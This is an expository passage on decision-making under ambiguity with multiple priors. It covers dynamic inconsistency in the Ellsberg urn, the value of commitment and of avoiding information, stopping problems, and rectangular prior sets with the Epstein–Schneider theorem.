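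### Rebuilding the prior set

All these rules start from the agent's existing priors, but engineers often build a new set instead. In *distributionally robust optimization*, a planner picks the action with the best worst case over a set of distributions estimated from data. *Fast Online Distributionally Robust Optimization via Data Compression* (2025) describes a popular version in which the set is a ball around the distribution observed so far, and the ball can shrink as more data arrive. *Collaborative-Online-Learning-Enabled Distributionally Robust Motion Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) uses data on how obstacles move to build the set that robots use to avoid collisions.

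Yanç (2026), in *The Price of Relearning*, shows that rebuilding the set can itself reverse a plan. There are two states, high and low. The agent's best estimate of the chance of high is 0.5, and its prior set runs from 0.3 to 0.7. A signal that is right with probability 0.8 then points to high. Prior-by-prior updating turns the ends of the interval into

0.8(0.3) / [0.8(0.3) + 0.2(0.7)] ≈ 0.63 and 0.8(0.7) / [0.8(0.7) + 0.2(0.3)] ≈ 0.90.

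The best estimate becomes 0.8. Suppose the agent can discard the inherited interval and build a new one around this estimate, from 0.7 to 0.9. It must choose between a certain 0.3 and a bet that pays 1 if the state is high and −1 if it is low. If it keeps the inherited interval, the bet's worst-case expected payoff is about 0.26, so it takes the certain payment. If it uses the new interval, the worst-case expected payoff is 0.4, so it takes the bet.

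Unlike in the urn example, the agent loses no hedge here. It already judges the cautious plan better before the signal. If it takes the certain 0.3 after the opposite signal under either plan, the cautious plan is worth 0.3 and the risky one 0.286. Prior-by-prior updating would have preserved that ranking.

Bayes' rule adds the same amount to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of every prior, in this case ln 4, or about 1.39. The inherited interval therefore keeps its pre-signal width of 1.69 in log-odds, while the rebuilt interval is only 1.35 wide. An agent that narrows its set in log-odds as data accumulate cannot end up with the set it would have inherited.

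Yanç's general theorem says that three properties cannot hold together:

- the prior set contains more than one distribution;
- rebuilding always gives the same set as prior-by-prior updating;
- the whole set shrinks to a single distribution that leaves every state possible.

The theorem requires that evidence can be arbitrarily weak, and that the shifts in log-odds it causes can be added and subtracted to come as close as we like to any other shift. The rebuilt sets must also be compact (closed and bounded, in log-odds) and vary continuously with the estimate. A signal that is always 80 per cent accurate is never weak, so the theorem does not cover the example above, though the reversal there does not depend on it. An agent can also become nearly certain without contradicting the theorem. After five signals for high and none for low, the inherited interval runs from about 0.998 to 0.9996,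 which is very narrow in probability but as wide as before in log-odds.

The *Price of Relearning* measures how much value the agent loses by rebuilding its set of priors. It is the value of the best plan the agent could have committed to, minus the value of what the agent will do if it rebuilds its set at each step and foresees its later choices. Both values use the original set, updated prior by prior. In the example, the loss once the signal has arrived is 0.3 − 0.263, or about 0.037. Yanç proves that, for a single choice with payoffs between −1 and 1, this loss is at most twice the largest difference between the worst-case values that the original and rebuilt sets can give to the same option. That difference is 0.137 here, so the limit is about 0.27.

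A positive price does not mean that the agent should have kept its old set, and Yanç does not treat that set as better informed. If the chance of high is 0.8, the risky bet has an expected payoff of 0.6, twice the certain payment. The cautious choice is better only if the chance is below 0.65, which covers a small part of the inherited interval. Over the rest of the interval, committing to caution would lower the agent's expected payoff.

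Rebuilding can also make an agent more cautious. Yanç considers a retailer that sets prices while learning how strongly customers react to them. It uses the same formula for its margin of error each time it rebuilds. If the standard deviation of its estimate halves, the rebuilt margin also halves, but the inherited margin falls to a quarter. Using supermarket data on three brands of orange juice, Yanç finds the rebuilt margin would be 1.63 to 2.22 times the inherited one. The retailer then charges less, and because lower prices reveal less about demand in this model, it stays uncertain for longer. Rebuilding lowered simulated revenue for all three brands, though we cannot tell from the historical data what it would have done in real shops.

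Rectangularity can keep an agent's choices consistent while the agent works from one original set, but it does not make a newly built set agree with the old one. Yanç's remedy is to keep the set's shape fixed in log-odds when rebuilding it. The agent can then recentre the set on each new estimate without reversing its plans, but it cannot narrow the set on that scale as it gathers more data.

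## What is it worth to such an agent to bind its later self?

In the urn example, an agent that foresees its reversal would give up to 1/6 of the prize to lock in its later bet. It would pay the same amount not to hear whether the ball is green. Economists disagree about whether these payments are sensible precautions or a sign that the agent's preferences are mistaken.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

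In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) studied a similar conflict, without uncertainty, in consumers whose plans change because of how they discount the future. Consumers who don't notice the conflict keep making savings plans and abandoning them, while those who do notice can remove the later options, attach a penalty to them, or choose a plan that takes their later disobedience into account. Strotz opens with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

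Agents facing this problem can be of three types. A *naive* agent expects to carry out its plan but follows its new preferences when the time comes. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices correctly and plans around them. A *resolute* agent carries out its original plan even though it would choose differently if it considered only what can still happen.

| Type | Expects to bet on, if the ball is not green | Actually bets on | Value at time 0 of what it gets | Would pay to fix the bet |
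|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | blue | red | 1/2 | nothing |
| Sophisticated | red | red | 1/2 | up to 1/6 |
| Resolute | blue | blue | 2/3 | nothing |

The sophisticated agent uses *consistent planning*. It starts with the last choice it might face, works out what it will prefer there, and crosses out every plan that requires anything else. It repeats this for each earlier choice until it reaches the present, where it picks what Strotz, quoted by Siniscalchi, calls "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow". In the urn, the agent will prefer red after "not green", so it crosses out the plan to bet on blue.

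If the later self is indifferent, consistent planning lets the earlier self decide. The agent in the previous section with a threshold of exactly 2/3 is indifferent after learning "not green", so it can count on betting on blue and gains nothing from binding its choice. If the prize on red were slightly larger, the later self would bet on red, and binding would be worth almost 1/6.

Siniscalchi defines sophistication by what a single agent prefers at time 0, without a theory of several selves playing a game against one another. Suppose the agent can buy one of three tickets, all of which pay 1 on green. If the ball is not green, the red ticket gives a bet on red, the blue ticket gives a bet on blue, and the open ticket lets the agent choose between the two bets. A sophisticated agent values the red ticket at 1/2, the blue ticket at 2/3 and the open ticket at 1/2. It prefers the blue ticket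 to the red one but would pay nothing extra for the option of betting on blue, which shows that it expects to choose red. A naive agent and a resolute agent would both pay 2/3 for the open ticket, so only their later choice between red and blue distinguishes them.

### The price of a binding choice

*Commitment value* is how much better the agent does, by its present evaluation, if it can fix its later choices now. If the urn agent leaves its choice open, it will end up with f, which is worth 1/2 at time 0. If it binds itself to bet on blue, it gets g, which is worth 2/3. With linear utility, a fee lowers the payoff by the same amount in every state, so the agent will accept any fee up to

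2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

How much the agent would pay to bind its later self depends on how much it stands to lose when the news removes its hedge. If green pays x instead of 1, a binding choice is worth x/3 − 1/6 when x is above 1/2, the difference between the initial values of the two plans. It is worth nothing when x is lower, because the agent doesn't reverse its plan. An agent that has a single prior and updates by Bayes' rule would never pay anything.

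The lock does not have to be unbreakable. After "not green", the agent values a bet on red at 2/5 and a bet on blue at 1/3, so it would pay up to 1/15 to switch to red. Any penalty larger than 1/15 for betting on red keeps it to the plan, and it never pays the penalty. The lock is worth less if the later self can toss a coin between the two colours, as Grünwald and Halpern allow. The coin toss is worth 7/12 at time 0, so commitment adds only 1/12.

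These prices come from the agent's worst-case evaluation, and the lock may turn out to be a bad purchase. Bet g wins with probability 2/3 however many balls are blue. Bet f wins with probability 1/2 if there are 45 blue balls but 5/6 if there are 15. So the lock could raise or lower the agent's true chance of winning by 1/6.

### Paying not to know

The agent can also protect its plan by avoiding the news. If it doesn't learn whether the ball is green, its preferences don't change and it still chooses g at time 1, whereas hearing the answer would lead it to choose f. Avoiding the news is therefore worth up to 1/6, the same as a lock. An agent that can already bind itself wouldn't pay to avoid the news, because the news would no longer affect its choice.

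Changing the updating rule does not remove this problem. Under maximum-likelihood updating, the agent reverses its plan when green pays nothing, switching from red, worth 1/3 at time 0, to blue, worth only 1/6. In that case it would pay 1/6 to remain ignorant.

*Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* (Galanis, 2019) proves that, for a broad class of preferences, an agent always welcomes free information exactly when it satisfies half of dynamic consistency. This half applies to any two options that pay the same unless some event occurs. If the agent prefers one of them after learning that the event has occurred, it must also have preferred that option beforehand. This requirement conflicts with the usual Ellsberg answers when the agent is also consequentialist.

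Galanis also proposes a weaker standard, under which an agent gives information some value if it is willing to trade at least a small share of what it gets without the information for the same share of what it gets with it. Some ambiguity-averse agents meet this standard, but the urn agent does not. Replacing a share *a* of bet g with bet f lowers the value at time 0 from 2/3 to 2/3 − *a*/6, so trading any share makes the agent worse off.

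### How a trader can exploit a naive agent

Suppose a naive agent holds f and a trader offers to swap it for g for a fee of 0.10. The agent values g at 1/6 more than f, so it accepts. If the ball turns out not to be green, the trader offers to reverse the swap for another 0.05. The agent now values f at 1/15 more than g, so it accepts again.

| Ball | Payoff from keeping f | Payoff after the trades |
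|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.85 |
| Blue | 0 | −0.15 |
| Green | 1 | 0.90 |

These trades form a *money pump* because they leave the agent worse off in every state than if it had never traded. The trader doesn't need to know anything about the urn, only how the agent's preferences will change. With only one piece of news, the trader can run the pump only once per draw and collect less than 1/6 + 1/15, or about 0.23.

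A resolute agent would make the first trade and refuse the second. A sophisticated agent that expects both offers would refuse the first, because it knows that accepting would leave it with f again, less two fees. But foreseeing its own preferences does not help if it doesn't expect the second offer. It will then consider g as good as a locked bet, and the trader can still surprise it after the news by offering to swap back.

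### Does refusing information show a mistake?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, use examples like these to argue against the view that Ellsberg's choices are rational. They argue that a naive agent can end up with an option that is worse in every state than another it could have had, and that a resolute agent lets sunk costs affect its choices, which a later section considers. A sophisticated agent refuses free information, and they compare such an agent to a statistician who prefers not to look at the available data. They find this refusal especially strange because economists introduced ambiguity to represent a lack of reliable information, so one would expect an ambiguity-averse agent to value information more than others do.

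Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept two good reasons for people to bind themselves, but argue that neither applies to the urn. One is that, in a game, a commitment can change what an opponent does. The other is that some urges have a physical basis and can't be reasoned away, which is why someone trying to give up smoking may throw away their cigarettes. In their view, the set of priors and the worst-case rule are tools the agent made to help it think about uncertainty, so it can change them if it dislikes the choices they lead to.

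Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that Ellsberg's choices come from habits that serve people well when someone else can manipulate the odds, but which they misapply in experiments. Siniscalchi doubts that so many subjects, from different countries and age groups, are making the same mistake. In a *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit the founders of ambiguity theory with exposing a real gap in standard Bayesian theory, which does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them.

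Siniscalchi agrees with them about naive agents but defends sophisticated ones. In the urn example, an agent that declines the information can choose its bet by its original preferences, whereas one that accepts it must use its updated preferences. The two options therefore differ in commitment as well as in information. Siniscalchi compares this to someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a certain 2. We can't conclude that this person likes risk, because the gamble also has a higher average payoff.

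We can find out how much the agent values information itself only if we let it commit to any plan in advance. Information then can't make the agent worse off, because the agent could always commit to ignoring it.

### When information and commitment cancel out

In the original urn, even an agent that can bind itself gains nothing from the news, since it can get g without it. Siniscalchi therefore changes the bets so that the news is useful. The agent must choose between option u, which pays 1 on red or green, and option d, which pays 1 on blue only. It can choose now, or first learn whether the ball is green. (Siniscalchi lets the number of blue balls range from 0 to 60, but the range of 15 to 45 gives the same pattern.)

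Without the news, u is the same as f and worth 1/2, while d is worth 1/6, so the agent takes u. With the news, it could take u if the ball is green and d otherwise. This plan pays on blue or green, so it produces g, which is worth 2/3 and which the agent could not get without the news.

But an agent that cannot bind itself will not follow this plan. After "not green", it faces the same choice between red and blue as in the original urn, and it prefers red. The agent therefore takes u whatever it hears and ends up with f.

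| Situation | What the agent gets | Value at time 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No news | f | 1/2 |
| News, with a binding plan | g | 2/3 |
| News, with a free choice later | f | 1/2 |

The news is worth 1/6 to the agent if it can bind its later self and nothing if it can't. Without that ability, the agent no longer has a reason to avoid the news, but it has no reason to pay for it either.

In another of Siniscalchi's examples, information keeps some of its value without commitment. A box holds a black or a white ball, and the agent wins 1 if it guesses the colour correctly. Before guessing, the agent sees a black or a white signal. Under one extreme prior, the ball and the signal are both black with probability 0.8 and never both white, and each of the two possible mismatches has probability 0.1. The other extreme prior reverses the colours. The prior set contains both priors and all their mixtures.

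Without the signal, either guess wins with a probability of at least 0.1. Following the signal wins with probability 0.8 under every prior. But if the signal says "black", the ball is certainly white under the second prior, so guessing black has a worst-case probability of winning of 0, compared with 1/9 for guessing white. The agent therefore guesses white after "black" and black after "white", and wins with probability 0.2. The signal raises the guaranteed probability of winning by 0.7 for an agent that can bind itself and by 0.1 for one that cannot.

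### How far does the reply succeed?

In all of these examples, the agent would accept free information if it could bind itself, and in the last it accepts even if it can't, so it does not dislike information as such. The last example also makes the agent's later preferences harder to defend. Before it sees the signal, the agent knows that following the signal wins 80 per cent of the time and opposing it wins 20 per cent, with no ambiguity about either figure, yet it also knows that it will oppose the signal.

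Paying for ignorance can also lead to a dominated result. Suppose the urn agent pays 0.10 not to hear whether the ball is green and then bets on blue. Whatever the colour of the ball, it ends up with 0.10 less than if it had heard the news for free and still bet on blue. Siniscalchi rejects naive choice because it can lead to dominated results, and says that sophisticated choice avoids them. The second claim is true only if we exclude plans, such as hearing the news and still betting on blue, that the agent knows it won't carry out even though nothing outside it prevents them.

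Whether we should exclude those plans depends on whether the agent can change its later preference. Siniscalchi sees no useful difference between a craving for cigarettes and a preference for red over blue, since both come from processes in the brain. He adds that an agent that disliked the preference could abandon the model that produced it. If the agent keeps the preference after reflection, on this view Al-Najjar and Weinstein are objecting only to dynamic inconsistency, which is already a premise of the discussion.

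This reply shows that a sophisticated agent can be coherent, but it doesn't fully explain why the agent would pay for a lock. If the agent can give up its later preference at will, it can get g without spending up to 1/6. If it can't, the lock makes sense for the same reason that a smoker who wants to quit throws away cigarettes. The case for paying is strongest when something fixes the later choice rule, such as an organization's procedures or a habit that the agent cannot break. Al-Najjar and Weinstein are right to ask what would fix that rule for an individual who has had time to reflect. But they haven't shown that such a person would always give up the Ellsberg choices rather than the consequentialism that helps produce the conflict.

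### Deciding when to stop searching

In the urn example, the agent receives one piece of news. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2024) instead studies an agent that learns continuously and must decide when to stop. In one illustration, a theorist tries to prove a theorem that may be false and incurs a steady cost while the search continues. A proof arrives at a constant average rate if the theorem is true, and never if it is false. The longer the theorist searches without finding a proof, the less likely the theorem is to be true. The theorist can stop at any time and declare the theorem true or false.

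Suppose a correct declaration is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0, search costs 0.1 a month, and, if the theorem is true, a proof arrives at a rate of one a month. A theorist with a single prior who is close to giving up should keep searching as long as the probability that the theorem is true is above 0.1, because at 0.1 the expected gain from another moment of searching equals its cost.

Now suppose the theorist's prior set gives the theorem a chance of between 0.5 and 0.8 of being true, and the theorist updates each prior separately. At the start, the lowest probability is the worst case, because the main worry is that the theorem is false and the search will be a waste. The best plan is to give up when the lowest probability reaches 0.1, which takes about 2.2 months. The highest probability is then still 0.31. Because the theorist is about to declare the theorem false, the main worry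 is now that it is true, and the worst case switches to the highest probability. A theorist who reaches this point will keep searching until the highest probability also falls to 0.1, about 1.4 months later.

The theorist's interval keeps its width in log-odds, like the inherited intervals in the previous section. The delay equals that width, ln 4 here, divided by the rate at which proofs arrive.

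If the theorist could set a binding deadline of 2.2 months, the search would be worth 0.79 at the start. Continuing for the full 3.6 months is worth 0.76, so the deadline is worth about 0.03.

A naive theorist always searches for 3.6 months unless a proof arrives. A sophisticated one who cannot set a deadline expects to search for too long and may give up early to prevent it. If the theorist were certain to stop, the worst case would be that the theorem is true, which favours more search, whereas if they were certain to continue, the worst case would be that it is false, which favours stopping. Auster and colleagues find that when ambiguity is large enough, the theorist hedges by stopping at random, at a rate that makes the expected payoff the same whether the theorem is true or false.

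With the numbers above, this happens between about 1.25 and 1.48 months. If no proof arrives, the theorist has about a 5 per cent chance of giving up in that period, well before the deadline the original plan would have set. Otherwise the theorist keeps searching for the full 3.6 months, as the naive theorist does.

In the extreme case, the prior set includes every probability from 0 to 1. The theorist then learns nothing from searching without finding a proof, because the set never changes. The theorist gives up at a constant rate of about 0.32 a month, so if the theorem is false, the search lasts 3.2 months on average. More generally, a larger prior set makes the first possible stopping time earlier and the last one later.

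Random stopping hedges only if the theorist imagines an opponent who must choose the probabilities without seeing the outcome of the randomization. Auster and colleagues also consider a theorist who cannot randomize. If ambiguity is large enough, this theorist gives up for certain at a particular point, even though they would keep searching shortly before and shortly after it. They stop there because it is their last good chance to avoid an overlong search.

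The theorist continues the long searches because the prior that is now the worst case still gives the theorem a reasonable chance of being true. Past costs play no part in the decision, though an observer could mistake it for the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue with a project because of what they have already spent on it.

An agent may also decline to learn even when its present and later preferences don't conflict. *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) studies an agent whose prior set rules out such conflicts. The agent chooses between a bet with known odds and an ambiguous one, and can pay to learn about the ambiguous bet first. The paper shows that more ambiguity makes the agent spend longer learning up to a point, beyond which it refuses to learn at all and takes the bet with known odds. Refusing information it would have to pay for is therefore weak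 evidence that an agent wants to bind its later self, while paying to avoid free information is much stronger evidence.

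## Which sets of priors remove the conflict?

Some agents that follow the worst-case rule never want to abandon a plan, so they would pay nothing for a lock. They differ from other worst-case agents in their sets of priors. The urn agent rates g highly at first because none of its priors combines a low chance of green with a low chance of blue given that the ball is not green. If one did, the agent would rate g poorly from the start.

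### Mixing the parts of different priors

Each of the urn agent's priors combines a chance that the ball is green with a chance that it is red if it is not green. With 45 blue balls, these chances are 1/6 and 2/5. With 15 blue balls, they are 1/2 and 2/3. A set of priors is *rectangular* if combining any of its beliefs about the next piece of news with any of its later beliefs gives a prior that is also in the set. A rectangular set that contains these two priors must also contain one with chances of 1/6 and 2/3, and another with chances of 1/2 and 2/5.

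The prior with chances of 1/6 and 2/3 gives red a probability of (5/6)(2/3) = 5/9. Every original prior gives red a probability of 1/3, so the original set is not rectangular.

To state this formally for a single piece of news, suppose the agent will learn which of the events E_1, …, E_n has occurred. The set P is rectangular if, for any priors p_0, p_1, …, p_n in P, it also contains

p_0(E_1) · p_1(· | E_1) + … + p_0(E_n) · p_n(· | E_n).

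Here p_0 supplies the chances of the different pieces of news, and p_i supplies the agent's belief after learning E_i. Epstein and Schneider extend the definition to any number of steps. At each point in the tree, let P_t be the set of updated priors and P_t⁺¹ the set of beliefs about what the agent will learn next. Then P is rectangular if, at every point,

P_t = { ∫ p_{t+1} dm : m in P_t⁺¹, and p_{t+1} in P_{t+1} after every possible piece of news }.

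With finitely many pieces of news, the integral is the weighted sum above. One direction of this equation holds for any set, because every prior is a combination of its own parts. The other direction requires the set to include combinations of parts from different priors. A set with only one prior always meets the condition, which then reduces to the law of iterated expectations. The combinations that a larger set needs depend on what the agent will learn and when, so, as Lim stresses, a set is rectangular only relative to a particular information structure.

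### The urn's rectangular hull

With three colours, we can draw each distribution as a point in a triangle. Each corner gives one colour probability 1, and that probability falls to zero at the opposite side. The original prior set is a line segment parallel to the side opposite the red corner, because the probability of red is always 1/3.

Distributions that agree on the chance of green lie on a line parallel to the side opposite the green corner. Distributions that agree on the chance of red if the ball is not green lie on a ray from the green corner. A rectangular set for this information structure is the region bounded by two such lines and two such rays. If we plot the two chances against each other, the region becomes a rectangle.

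The *rectangular hull* of a prior set is the smallest rectangular set that contains it. For the urn, the hull combines every chance of green between 1/6 and 1/2 with every chance of red given not green between 2/5 and 2/3. Each bet has its lowest value at one of the hull's four corners.

| Chance of green | Chance of red if not green | Equivalent urn (red, blue, green) | Chance that f wins | Chance that g wins |
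|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 2/5 | 30, 45, 15 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1/6 | 2/3 | 50, 25, 15 | 13/18 | 4/9 |
| 1/2 | 2/5 | 18, 27, 45 | 7/10 | 4/5 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 30, 15, 45 | 5/6 | 2/3 |

Bet f is still worth 1/2, but g falls from 2/3 to 4/9. The agent now prefers f both at the start and after learning "not green". Locking in blue would make it worse off by 1/18, and it has no reason to avoid the news. The money pump also fails, because an agent holding f refuses the trader's first offer.

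But with the hull as its prior set, the agent no longer makes the Ellsberg choice. It prefers red to blue whatever green pays. If green pays nothing, red is worth 1/5 and blue 1/6, and if green pays 1, red is worth 1/2 and blue 4/9. The agent is still averse to ambiguity, since it values a bet on green at 1/6 and a bet against green at 1/2, which add up to less than 1. These two values are the same as under the original set, because moving to the hull never changes the value of a bet that the next piece of news will settle. The move lowered the value of g because learning "not green" does not settle g.

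Epstein and Schneider, who construct this hull, do not recommend it for the urn. They conclude that a worst-case agent can be dynamically consistent, but that ambiguity makes consistency problematic in some settings.

### Working backwards from the next step

We can also build a rectangular set directly from one-step-ahead beliefs, which are beliefs about what the agent will learn next. At each point in the tree, we choose any set of these beliefs. We then work backward from the end of the tree, combining each belief about the next piece of news with every way of picking one of the later beliefs already constructed for each possible piece of news. The result is the only rectangular set with the chosen one-step-ahead beliefs, and it is the largest set that has them.

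The same procedure gives the value of a plan. If h_t is what plan h pays at time t and β is the discount factor, then

V_t(h) = u(h_t) + β · min over m in P_t⁺¹ of E_m[V_{t+1}(h)].

At each point, the agent needs only the plan's values one step later and the worst belief about the next piece of news. In the urn, g is worth 1/3 after "not green" and 1 after "green". The worst belief gives green a chance of 1/6, so at time 0, g is worth

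(5/6)(1/3) + (1/6)(1) = 4/9.

Replacing 1/3 with 2/5 gives 1/2 for f. Neither calculation uses the full set of priors, and Epstein and Schneider note that applied work can often do without it too. In a *robust Markov decision process*, the planner knows only a range of possible probabilities for each action's outcomes. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a backward calculation works for every choice of rewards, starting point and discount factor only if the set of possible probabilities is rectangular.

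### The theorem

Enlarging the prior set may seem like just one way to repair the urn agent. Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent which applies the worst-case rule at every point, and considers only what can still happen, has no other way to be dynamically consistent. Their theorem concerns an agent's preferences at every point in the tree and assumes that:

- preferences at each point depend only on what the agent knows and what can still happen;
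- they satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions, suitably adapted, at every point;
- the ranking of lotteries with known odds does not depend on the state or the date;
- the agent is dynamically consistent;
- every event the agent might learn about matters to some choice at time 0.

Preferences meet all five conditions exactly when a closed, convex and rectangular set of priors represents them. Every prior in this set gives every possible event a positive probability. At each point, the agent updates each prior separately and ranks plans by their lowest expected discounted utility. The preferences determine the prior set and the discount factor uniquely.

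The result is simpler when all payoffs come at the end. An agent with maxmin preferences at every point is then dynamically consistent if and only if its prior set is rectangular and it updates prior by prior. This parallels the standard Bayesian result that an agent with expected-utility preferences at every point is dynamically consistent if and only if it updates by Bayes' rule.

The theorem derives prior-by-prior updating from dynamic consistency rather than assuming it. This is compatible with rules that drop priors which fit the news badly, because on a rectangular set those rules lead to the same beliefs. Suppose the urn agent adopts the hull, learns "not green", and uses maximum-likelihood updating. It keeps only the priors with a 1/6 chance of green, and after the news these still give every chance of red from 2/5 to 2/3. A lower likelihood threshold would keep more priors but give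 the same range. Dropping priors by likelihood removes no later beliefs, because the set pairs every later belief with every chance of the news.

### Why each direction holds

Suppose first that the prior set is rectangular. We can then find a plan's worst case by choosing the probabilities of the news separately from the belief after each piece of news. The plan's value at the start is therefore the lowest average of its values after the news, over all the allowed probabilities of the news. If one plan is at least as good as another after every piece of news, its average is at least as high for any given probabilities. Its lowest average is then at least as high too, so the agent also finds it at least as good at the start.

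With a rectangular set of priors, Grünwald and Halpern's bookie also gains nothing by waiting for the news. Under the original set, a bookie who chose before the news had to settle on one number of blue balls, but now the bookie can choose the worst belief for each answer in advance. Each plan therefore has the same value in the early and late games.

The other direction starts from preferences and has to recover the set. Epstein and Schneider proceed in four steps.

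1. Dynamic consistency implies that if two plans pay the same now and have the same value after every piece of news, they must have the same value now. The present value of a plan therefore depends only on its current payoff and its later values, and it cannot fall when those later values rise.
2. The rule that turns later values into a present value inherits the properties behind Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula. It must therefore take the lowest average over some set of beliefs about the next piece of news.
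3. For plans that the next piece of news settles completely, the original prior set must give the same values as this new set. Maxmin preferences determine their closed and convex set of priors uniquely, so the new set must be the original set's own one-step-ahead beliefs.
4. The agent can therefore evaluate any plan either with its original priors or with all the combinations of one-step-ahead and later beliefs. Both methods represent the same preferences, so by the same uniqueness result, the two sets of priors are identical. The original set is then rectangular.

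An argument by induction then shows that the agent's later beliefs are the Bayesian updates of its initial priors.

Part of this result appeared earlier in Sarin and Wakker's *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* (1998), which found conditions under which an agent with a set of priors can keep dynamic consistency and consequentialism while using the same type of model at every stage. This is harder for agents who weight known probabilities by the rank of the outcomes, who can do it only if they depart from expected utility in at most one stage. Epstein and Schneider credit Sarin and Wakker with observing, in a special setting, that a rectangular set implies dynamic consistency, and Katsutoshi Wakai with independently reaching a similar characterization.

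In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) extend rectangularity beyond the worst-case rule. Their *generalized rectangularity* applies to an agent who has one rule for valuing a whole plan at once and another for valuing what will happen one step ahead. It requires the plan's value under the first rule to equal the value of its continuations under the second. If both rules take ordinary averages, this requirement is the law of iterated expectations.

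We can also use the condition as a test by taking the agent's rule for whole plans as given and looking for a one-step-ahead rule that matches it. No such rule exists in the original urn, because g is never worth more than f after the news, and a rule that rises with later values therefore can't rank g above f at the start.

Marinacci and colleagues also find that the consistent models are fairly restrictive. If an agent meets their conditions, adding the same amount of utility to every outcome cannot change its attitude to ambiguity. If it also likes to hedge, its preferences must be *variational*. Such an agent considers a wide range of distributions but penalizes the less plausible ones more, so they influence its choices less. Maxmin is the special case where each penalty is either zero or infinite.

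### When the set is rectangular from the start

The urn agent knows that blue and green balls total 60, which links the two parts of each prior. The hull discards this link. Many other problems have no such link, because the uncertainty is naturally described one step at a time.

Epstein and Schneider give the example of an *ambiguous random walk*. A number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 each period. The chance of an upward move lies between (1 − κ)/2 and (1 + κ)/2, where κ measures the ambiguity. If κ is 0, the agent has a single prior, under which every move is a fair coin toss. If κ is 0.2, the chance of an upward move can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 in each period, regardless of earlier moves. In a version of this setting, Marinacci and colleagues compare the agent to someone who sees one draw from a new Ellsberg urn every period.

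Suppose a bet pays 1 if the number is back at 0 after two periods. Whether the number first moves up or down, the lowest chance that it then returns to 0 is 0.4. The bet is therefore worth 0.4 both at the start and after the first move. An agent that prefers the bet to a guaranteed 0.35 at the start will still prefer it after the first move.

In the worst case here, the second move has a 0.6 chance of going in the same direction as the first, whether the first was up or down. This would be strange if one coin with a fixed unknown bias decided both moves, but it is reasonable if a new coin decides each move.

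The one-step-ahead beliefs can also depend on what has already happened. In a second example from Epstein and Schneider, a quantity such as income tends to return to its average, but the agent is unsure how quickly. Suppose that between 50 and 90 per cent of any gap remains after one period. If income is 10 below average, the worst case for the next period is 9 below, and if it is 10 above, the worst case is 5 above. The agent therefore acts as if bad times last longer than good ones, without being dynamically inconsistent.

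Engineers and economists who study robust control often start from a reference model and consider every model within a certain statistical distance of it, measured over the whole future rather than step by step. Epstein and Schneider show that this set of models is not rectangular, and suggest replacing it with its rectangular hull. They distinguish the probability laws an agent considers possible from the priors that represent its preferences, since those priors may also reflect the agent's reasoning about later choices. They see no intuitive choice that the hull would rule out in this case, though they admit they cannot prove there is none.

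The distinction helps explain why the urn's hull includes urns with 18 or 50 red balls even though the agent knows there are 30. On this view, the agent doesn't consider those urns possible and uses them only to calculate values. But it then values a bet on red at 1/5 when it knows the chance of winning is 1/3. Backward reasoning produces the lower figure, but it isn't clear why the agent should accept it.

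### Adding experts to a panel

Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2022), in *Dynamically consistent objective and subjective rationality*, give a reason to adopt the hull. They consider a government advised by a panel of climate scientists, each with a different probability distribution. If all the experts think one policy has a higher expected utility than another, the government prefers it. If they disagree, the government uses the worst-case rule, judging each policy by the lowest expected utility any expert assigns to it.

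In their example, experts disagree about how much the world would warm if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubled. The experts all give low warming a probability of 1/3, but they give medium warming probabilities between 1/6 and 1/2. This is the urn example with low, medium and high warming in place of red, blue and green. If the government will learn whether warming is high before it acts, it can reverse its choice of policy, as the urn agent does.

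Bastianello and colleagues propose adding experts to the panel, under three conditions:

- The new panel never agrees unanimously on a ranking that the old panel did not support.
- The two panels agree about policies whose results depend only on the news.
- After any piece of news, the new panel accepts every ranking that the old panel would have accepted unanimously.

They then choose the largest panel that meets these conditions, because a smaller one could still lead to reversals. This panel is the rectangular hull, which is therefore both the most cautious enlargement of the original panel that meets them and the smallest that is rectangular.

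Each new expert combines one original expert's probabilities for the news with other original experts' beliefs after each piece of news. For example, a new expert might give high warming a probability of 1/6, as the original expert who thought it least likely did. If warming is not high, the new expert might consider low warming twice as likely as medium, as a different original expert did. This new expert gives low warming a probability of 5/9, although every original expert gave it 1/3.

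*Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2020) similarly derives the hull from the evidence available to one agent. In its example, the agent knows only that an urn holds 100 balls, with as many red as yellow and as many blue as pink. A bet that pays 1 on blue or yellow therefore wins with a probability of exactly 1/2. The agent will learn either that the drawn ball is red or blue, or that it is yellow or pink. In both cases, the chance of winning could then be anything from 0 to 1, so the agent would prefer a certain payoff of 1/2.

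Given the evidence, the bet and the certain 1/2 are equally good, but dynamic consistency requires the agent to prefer the certain 1/2 from the start. Ceron and Vergopoulos favor dynamic consistency, arguing that the agent should recognize in advance that the bet will become ambiguous. In the hull, the number of yellow balls no longer has to match the number of red ones, so the agent loses its hedge and values the bet at 0. They add that the hull introduces no new priors when the evidence is already rectangular, so the enlargement is not arbitrary.

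The case for the hull is weaker when the hull overturns something the evidence had settled. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020), an earlier version of the panel paper, lets the number of blue balls range from 0 to 60. Every expert then gives g a 2/3 chance of winning and a bet on red alone a 1/3 chance. But the hull includes an expert who is certain that the ball is red, because this expert combines the view that there are no green balls with the view that a ball that isn't green must be red. The most pessimistic value of g is now 0, while a bet on red alone is worth 1/9, so the government prefers the bet on red.

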